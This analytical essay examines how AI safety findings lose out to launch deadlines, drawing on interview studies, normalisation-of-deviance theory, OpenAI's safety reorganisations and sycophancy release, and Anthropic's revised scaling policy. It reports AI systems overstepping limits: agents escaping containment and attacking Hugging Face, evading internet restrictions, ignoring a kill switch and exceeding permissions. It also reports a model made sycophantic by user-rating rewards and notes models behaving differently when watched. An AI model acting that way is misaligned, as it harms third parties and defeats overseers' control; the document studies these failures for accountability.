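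This matches the economic argument that safety work survives most easily when it also helps deployment. Acting on the cyberattack finding would do little for deployment, because most victims of an attack would not be the company's customers, and a user who gets help with one wouldn't complain about quality. Unless a law requires the check or managers fear bad publicity, the risk team can't justify it with reasons its colleagues already accept.

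### Persuasion in place of authority

Someone on the product side still has to agree to act. A former member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had managers, engineers and designers but no product of its own, so it had to find products to work on. Another described looking for people who would let the team try its ideas on their products. Dave asked around to find out who had influence in a product team before he presented his results. Ayesha, the doctoral student who had worked at several companies, had to send engineers requests but avoid sending too many. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them, and Ali and colleagues report that they sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. As a result, the products that get the most scrutiny may be those whose developers were already the most careful.

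Many product managers may not know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten in their own networks, all at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is consistent with what the ethics staff said.

Safety staff usually had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix may threaten a launch and measurement doesn't. One team added a fairness metric to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so every engineer running a comparison could see it. Getting engineers to act on the metric was harder. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could describe their measurements in detail but knew little about how product teams had made the final decision.

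Some of them thought this was how it should be. The applied scientist who couldn't test the customer version was frustrated when product teams gave up safety for speed, but still believed product managers should decide, because they must also consider cost and whether the model is useful. That position is reasonable, since a safety team that could block anything might never approve a useful but imperfect product, but it assumes the manager will listen. Before a major launch, the same scientist had once been told that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

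The scientist also described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them, but the product team saw the ability to answer such requests as a selling point. As a compromise, the product team kept the disputed feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. If the product team had no new evidence that the feature was safe, the compromise displaced the safety goal, even though the product became more restrictive overall.

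### Who has to prove what

The same test result can either delay a launch or fail to, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evaluator on the risk team tries the split-up request 50 times and gets useful help three times. If the head of product has to show that the model is safe, those three answers are enough to delay the launch. If the risk team has to show that it is dangerous, the head of product can say that three answers in a laboratory don't prove that a real criminal would succeed.

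*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this burden shifts under production pressure, the push from schedules, rivals and budgets to reduce whatever slows output. At first the people who want to launch must make their case, but after a few missed dates the burden falls on the people who want to wait, without anyone having to announce the change. This had already happened at the company where James was an intern, and his team had to prove that slowing a platform down would cost less than not slowing it down.

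Production pressure can arise without a market. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories that were trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. As a result, the late shift ran the test, without recognising that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

The standard of proof can also come from outside the company. One expert interviewed by Ren and colleagues had tested a government chatbot by trying to make it use terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. A harmful answer that contained none of those terms would pass such a test. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out. A company can meet that aim without any evidence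 that its product is safe, provided a competitor's product is worse.

Rakova and colleagues found something similar several years earlier. Their interviewees most often described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and decision-makers who responded only to outside pressure. If these problems are typical, a finding that no journalist or regulator knows about is less likely to be acted on, however good the evidence is.

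### A document, a filter or a later release

A finding that can't stop the launch is seldom dropped at once. It may go into a risk assessment, or the two teams may agree to schedule repairs. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff often negotiated fixes over several releases instead of insisting on all of them before the first. At companies with formal reviews, essential changes had to come before release, and those that would take longer got a lower priority. This can be a sensible way to use scarce engineers, but the next release will have its own deadline, and a repair that was too slow for this one will probably be too slow for that one too.

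Companies also choose quick fixes that don't address the cause. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke some of its other systems. In the invented case, engineers might add a filter that catches the exact requests the evaluator used. The company has a good reason to launch if she rewords the requests and the filter still catches them, but if nobody tests it, the company will record the risk as "mitigated" in its risk register while the model remains about as dangerous as before.

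The applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose such "band-aid" fixes nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff weren't involved. The same person described the scripts, the three-month warning and the disputed feature, so much of the study's most vivid evidence is one person's experience. Other interviewees supported the general picture, and people working on generative AI at different companies said that some problems that made the news after a launch had been known internally beforehand.

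A few of the interviewees, however, defended early release. They argued that no team can foresee every problem, and that watching how people use a product is better than making overcautious guesses. One agreed with their company's decision to market a new system as experimental, since users would then expect mistakes. That may be fair to users who accept the risk, but it doesn't protect someone who is attacked with the system's help.

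Formal reviews made a difference at some companies. Ahlawat and colleagues describe reviews that began as voluntary, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, and became compulsory once leaders backed them. Teams that expected a review had to think about possible harms in advance, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had also seen compulsory assessments, after which a committee had to approve any sensitive use. However, the scientist who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures. A review that ensures somebody hears a concern may still not lead to action.

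Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often a product change pushes a bias measure past its threshold and still gets approved. The same count would work for safety tests. A company that did this for a year would know whether its reviews ever changed a decision, which it can't reliably learn from interviewing its safety staff.

### After the reorganisation

When a company reorganises often, promises to fix something later can be forgotten. James had three bosses during a three-month internship, and he couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned or which projects they had tried. He thought managers were treating the organisation chart like the product, changing it a little whenever they believed a metric might improve. Other people told Ali and colleagues that frequent reorganisations strained product teams too. They particularly damage safety work that relies on persuasion,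 because staff have to persuade every new manager from scratch.

Written records often don't replace what people knew when they left. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of models that nobody fully understood any more because the original developers had gone. Several of their interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interview. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer informally took over some of the work. In the invented company, the evaluator might move to another product and the head of product might get promoted. Nobody would then have a reason to open the document that records the agreed repair.

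### What it costs to object

The risk team could refuse to accept any of this and go to the chief executive. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, told Ali and colleagues that being loud about slowing things down was risky because the normal process had no place for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He had realised that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become an unprotected whistleblower. He also thought that the people who had to tell a team to stop a launch were often too junior to make that decision.

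The risk is greater for some people than for others. Ayesha observed that those who cared most about the work often came from marginalised groups, and several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. Red teamers in China also had little status. In one government project, six junior people attacked a system that seventeen senior engineers defended, and in another the red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues found that being outnumbered also put red teamers under social pressure. One said his boss had implied at the start that they shouldn't be too harsh on the defenders.

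When employees decide not to object, executives also get less information. An executive who hears no complaints may conclude that there are no serious problems, especially if the last few launches went well.

### What has changed since

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. They found that practitioners are more aware of the risks, companies have made the work more professional and routine, and more teams use toolkits and guidelines. Rakova and colleagues had described several of these developments as emerging. But practitioners still often lack training and organisational support, and the tools often don't suit the product they are working on.

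The review isn't entirely independent confirmation, because its selection criteria would include some of the studies described here. Its sources also have similar weaknesses. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. About 80 per cent included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The Chinese red-teaming study is therefore more useful than its size suggests. It found late testing, weak testers and box-ticking in another country and among people with a different job, so these problems are less likely to come only from the culture of a few American firms.

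### From one launch to many

After the risk team loses this first argument, the company launches with its filter, and no attack follows. Before the next launch, somebody points out that the team managed without the full six-week check last time. The launch after that goes ahead with a two-week check, and new employees learn that this is how long a check takes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle launch.

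Barkett and colleagues emphasise that this process can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An older explanation of corporate wrongdoing, the "amoral calculator", describes managers who weigh the consequences of following a rule against those of breaking it, then choose to break it. Under normalisation, managers believe they are meeting the standard because the standard has loosened. Larger fines might deter managers who break rules deliberately, but they have much less effect on those who don't think they are breaking any.

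Production pressure gives people a reason to shorten safety checks, and past success makes the shorter checks look safe. A clean record is some evidence of safety, though usually weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If each launch carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a company still has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten launches without one. If the risk is 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should, after ten clean launches, be only about 60 per cent confident that the risk is the lower one. This calculation also assumes that every launch is alike. If each new model can do more than the last, the record covers only systems less capable than the one about to be launched.

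Structural secrecy keeps people from noticing. This is Vaughan's term for how divided work and layers of reporting stop safety information from reaching decision-makers, even if nobody hides anything. The evaluator writes eight pages about the split-up requests. Her manager summarises them in a paragraph, and the head of product puts a green mark beside "cyber risk" on a slide for the chief executive. Each of them honestly left out what seemed least important, but the chief executive doesn't learn that nobody tested the filter with new wording.

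Some organisations go further and discourage bad news. Kroll and colleagues recall that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". They also describe Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department found in a test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

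The last mechanism Barkett and colleagues describe is the erosion of independent oversight, as regulators and the companies they supervise come to trust each other and stop checking. They argue that AI developers are especially exposed because these companies write their own safety policies, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed.

### How strong is the case for drift?

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the Challenger disaster, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure. But investigators produced those records because something had gone wrong. If a thousand organisations let their standards slip and three of them have disasters, a researcher who studies only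 those three will find drift every time, but will learn nothing about the other 997 or about whether careful organisations have fewer disasters. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. But that review examined how researchers had applied the idea of normalisation, so it is not surprising that it found examples.

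Kroll and colleagues list similar dangers, including constant time pressure, suppressed bad news and safety reviews without a veto. They also worked backwards from disasters, so their agreement doesn't solve the selection problem. One of them, Andrew Smart of Google Research, also co-wrote the study by Ali and colleagues.

There is less direct evidence about AI developers than about the historical cases. When Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted at these companies, they cite four works, including a theoretical model of an AI race from 2016 and a book about superintelligence from 2014. Both are too old to be evidence of how today's developers decide on a launch. The interviews with James and with the applied scientist are better evidence for the claim, even though they come from a handful of people. For structural secrecy, the paper relies partly on the public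 statements of safety researchers who left. Like companies that have had accidents, people who resign in protest are not a random sample.

The idea is also difficult to apply to a young industry. NASA and Boeing had established procedures, so investigators could show where people had departed from them, but AI developers are still writing theirs. Barkett and colleagues note that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. This may make drift easier, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because a critic could call almost any change deviance and the company could call it progress. They concede that staff departures and revised safety policies would also be consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

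According to the paper, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. A visible failure like this interrupts the run of good luck that lets a developer believe its systems are safer than they are. How the developer then changes its standards is a better test of drift than the failure itself.

Barkett and colleagues also propose a broader test, which they have not yet carried out. Researchers would collect every revision of the leading developers' safety policies and compare the dates with other events. Revisions should follow new information about risk if the companies are learning, but follow rivals' launches and become more permissive over time if their standards are drifting. These patterns can be hard to tell apart because a rival's launch can also bring information about risk, for example by showing how people misuse a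 similar model. Reviewers should therefore judge whether each revision tightened or loosened a policy before they see what else happened that month.

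## What happened to safety teams and their resources at OpenAI?

OpenAI has broken up or rearranged its safety teams several times since 2024. The public evidence about how this happened is unusually rich but varies in quality. OpenAI has published its own account of a promise it made in 2023 and of a faulty release in 2025. Three former safety staff, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and David Robinson, explained under their own names why they left. Much of the other evidence comes from anonymous interviews with journalists, and OpenAI disputes some of it.

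### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, the head of alignment. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. Such research needs a lot of computing power, or "compute", which mostly means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

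The promise was less definite than it sounded. It covered 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company later doubled its supply, the same amount would be 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem, rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

The announcement also didn't include a schedule. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, and gave three possible readings. The table shows each as a percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. For the third reading, that person suggested 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, and the table uses 1 per cent.

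| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

If the team received 1 per cent in its first year, OpenAI delivered a twentieth of what it owed under the first reading, a fifth under the second and all of it under the third. The four years run until July 2027, so under the third reading the company could still claim to be keeping its commitment.

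About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 per cent. It received far less through the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

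According to a summary by Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Even if the total had doubled since July 2023, that share would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 total, still below the 5 per cent in the second reading.

Kahn's sources agreed about the shortage but not about when it began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the team's access to compute then got worse, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. By their account, his influence had protected the team until he fell out with Altman. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. If so, even a founder with a seat on the board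 could not get the chips from the managers who controlled the budget.

### The end of Superalignment

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned within days. The company then told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended by telling OpenAI's employees he believed they could change its culture.

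Leike had run the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got. Others may have had more reason to stay silent. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But the threat alone could have kept people silent, so the number who complained publicly is a poor guide to how many had complaints.

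Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing, and less on theories about how to make future, more powerful models safe. This could be a reasonable change of research strategy, but they announced it after the team had already gone without the chips. They based the change on a view about which research is most useful, and did not claim to have learned that superintelligent systems would be less dangerous, or easier to control, than OpenAI had thought in 2023.

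Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, considered more innocent explanations for the safety team's disbanding. OpenAI might have discovered that its systems would be safe, or would never be powerful enough to threaten anyone, in which case the team was obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. Salib found this implausible because both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also thought honest disagreement about the risk could not justify disbanding the team ten months after the company had called the danger existential. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded.

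That conclusion leaves out the possibility that the company's leaders still wanted the research but thought it would go better inside other teams. Holmes raised this possibility at the time in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

This episode meets most of the test for displacement. OpenAI had stated its safety goal publicly, and Altman and Brockman's reply contained no new evidence about the risk or the safeguards. The conflict with a deployment target is harder to establish. Leike blamed products, but Kahn's sources did not say who got the chips the team was refused. Some may have gone to ChatGPT and some to research on models with no launch date yet. The goal was probably displaced, but it is less certain that products displaced it.

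There is little sign that other teams took up the promise. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person, had left. That estimate came from a former researcher, not from company records. Tech Brew recounts that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known who did this work, but the answer is odd from a company that had promised a fifth of its compute to the problem.

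### Less time to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's main model, a few days before Leike resigned. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that leaders had set the launch date in advance and that safety staff had to fit their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. The sources also said the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

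The Financial Times published a similar report in April 2025, again based mostly on anonymous sources. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some now had less than a week for a new model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

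Automation could make this a justified revision, like the ten-day method that replaces a six-week check in the invented company. Automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, so they may find known dangers faster than people do, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought to write a question about. OpenAI could find out whether the new tests are as good as the old ones by running both on the same model and comparing the results. Saying that the new tests are efficient doesn't show this. On the reported facts, the GPT-4o launch looks more like displacement than the later case does, because staff described a fixed date that limited testing time, and the company did not claim that a better method had made the extra time unnecessary.

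In October 2024 Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned, and the company moved the members of his AGI Readiness team to other groups. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, and Brundage wrote that neither was ready. He also said he wanted more freedom to do research and publish. Although OpenAI lost a team that advised on its readiness, nobody has identified a launch that the team opposed or a resource that it lost to a product, so the test cannot show displacement here.

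### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest view of an actual launch decision. It describes how an update to GPT-4o, released in late April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic, and why the company's checks didn't prevent this. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

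The fault began in training. OpenAI improves a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This resembles the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with a model in place of the worker. Once training rewarded one-click ratings from users, it gave less weight to qualities that are harder to score.

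Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the updated model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style.

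None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. No test in that process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for some other faults, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

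Expert testers had raised what OpenAI called "subjective flags" about a model with good test results, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The users' ratings could not show whether the testers' concern was justified. Suppose a woman who is furious with her brother asks ChatGPT to help her write to him. A sycophantic model tells her she is right and makes the message harsher, and she gives it a thumbs-up. A model that writes a good, calm message may get a thumbs-up too. Good ratings are likely in both cases, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the model is sycophantic, and a flattering model might even score higher.

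This case meets the test for displacement fairly well. The goal already existed, since the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. User approval took priority over the experts' doubts, although it was evidence that the model was popular, not that it was safe. The testers were left to prove that something was wrong, and they had only an impression to offer. But nobody knowingly chose popularity over honesty, because nobody had identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't mention a launch date that forced the decision. The case is partly one of means–ends decoupling, because the company carried out its checks but they could not detect the fault.

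The account comes only from OpenAI, and it does not specify how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them. The central admission is still credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a warning it had failed to heed.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring that version could not undo what people had already done on the updated model's advice, though supporters of early release could call the response a success because the company found and reversed the fault within days. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update had seriously misled one in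 100,000 of them, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test certain models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most significantly, it committed to blocking launches on the basis of expert judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps to this, a tester with a vague but serious worry will have a better chance of delaying a release. But OpenAI did not give testers a veto, so the people who approve launches still decide how much that worry counts.

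### Three changes in 2026

In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission among its staff and the public. OpenAI described the change as routine and made the team's leader its "chief futurist". Because the group didn't test models or approve launches, its closure is weak evidence about whether OpenAI put a deployment target ahead of safety.

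In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as OpenAI brought its research and safety teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

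Chen argued that the change would give safety staff more influence. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This responds to the common complaint that product teams consult safety staff too late, but a role in shaping decisions does not by itself give safety staff the power to stop them. Because the research organisation builds the models, the safety teams now report at least partly through the people whose work they check. Whether that weakens them depends on how the company judges Glaese, particularly whether it counts a delayed model against her.

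The reorganisation can't have been a response to OpenAI's worst safety failure of the summer, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. News of the reorganisation appeared on 10 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not discover its agents' likely role until 20 July.

The third change is disputed. On 17 August, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting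 to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, senior staff in different areas are now responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether this still counts as a team. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts". Constantin's main concern was that no single team could see all the risks together. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain oversees all three areas.

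What happens before a launch matters more than the name. Some dangers involve more than one field, such as an AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to get instructions for making a pathogen. If the cyber leader considers the break-in and the biology leader considers the instructions, each may find the risk acceptable, and somebody still has to judge the combination. The change may have done little harm if Jain has the time and authority to do that, but it has made structural secrecy more likely if she only receives three separate summaries.

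According to Engadget's account of the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing, after Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That suggests a commercial motive. But neither account identifies a check that OpenAI dropped or shortened because of the change, so the available evidence does not show whether it displaced safety goals or only simplified the organisation.

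### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and explained why in a 3 October Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He led the company's work on safety transparency, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He was responsible for writing system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. Some reports exaggerated his position. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* called him the "former safety lead", but Heidecke and then Jain had been in charge of safety.

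According to The Indian Express, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (its written policy on catastrophic risks), and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He could therefore compare what the company had planned to check with what it reported for each launch.

Robinson criticised OpenAI's method, which the company calls "iterative deployment": releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this had worked well for the company but that the consequences of failure were growing along with the technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that his former colleagues were smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it sprinted "from one launch to the next".

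Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Mint reports that he also wanted new science before anyone built much more capable systems, so that researchers could first ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. This is hard to test because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

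His description of decent people under constant time pressure closely fits the theories of displacement, and he had no obvious reason to flatter colleagues he was criticising. But it is one person's judgement of a culture. The failures he cited, including the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that did not stop an agent, happened while OpenAI was testing its models, not because it had released one too soon. They show that its precautions were inadequate, but not that a launch date had overridden a specific safety goal. To show that, he would need to identify a launch where the schedule prevented a check that staff wanted.

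Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also believed he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but that the company's speed made this close to impossible. People who stayed may disagree with him, or may agree but have less freedom to say so. Mint notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Without knowing what they disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether this was ordinary enforcement or a warning to critics.

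OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working with more outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done both that summer and autumn.

### Pauses and a shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had got around restrictions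 on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Next Web said more bluntly that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

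In this case OpenAI put a safety goal ahead of a conflicting deployment target, which is evidence against the view that launch dates always prevail there. The decision is also consistent with the company's promise, after the sycophancy release, to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

But this was an easier case than many. An agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because a business that asks it to reorganise some files doesn't want it to log into the payroll system. OpenAI also had a very similar model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing on 3 September. It made the decision after two months of embarrassing incidents, while journalists, senators and rivals were watching. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff were unusually influential during a public crisis, so the same test result might have had less influence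 a year earlier.

A harder case would be a danger that customers would never notice, found in a quiet month, in a model OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor. It would also help to know who decided to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If Jain's staff could have held the model back over the objections of the people launching it, they have the authority to stop a release. If Altman made the decision after weighing their advice and agreeing with it, the next safety team to find a problem will have to persuade him again.

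## Do written safety commitments hold when they would delay a release?

A company can decide in advance which findings will hold a model back, so that its safety staff don't have to win the argument again before every launch. Several AI developers have published policies to do this, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a developer must have in place for a model with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023 and dropped the framework's central promise in February 2026.

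### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

A safety framework needs a capability threshold, a required safeguard, and a person or body who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the company has put the safeguard in place. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model that crossed it needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from most thieves other than governments that targeted the company specifically.

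Anthropic staff tested the model and wrote a report arguing that it was well below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, decided whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which put the burden of proof on those who said the model was safe.

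If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate.

Anthropic told its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on the policy, about a decision to deploy before going ahead, but neither made the decision. The two people who judged the model could also propose changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Trust. Under similar rules at the invented company, the head of product could skip the six-week check only if her boss and the head of risk agreed, but those two could also ask the board to shorten the check.

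### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier text with a complete rewrite.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans, and to recommend stricter safeguards for the whole industry without promising to follow them alone |
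| If safeguards are missing | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Future safety work | Safeguards that each threshold requires | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead partly because its own models add little to the risk, if the board and the Trust approve |

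Both duties to delay in version 3.0 apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither duty applies if even one serious competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, a situation Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for.

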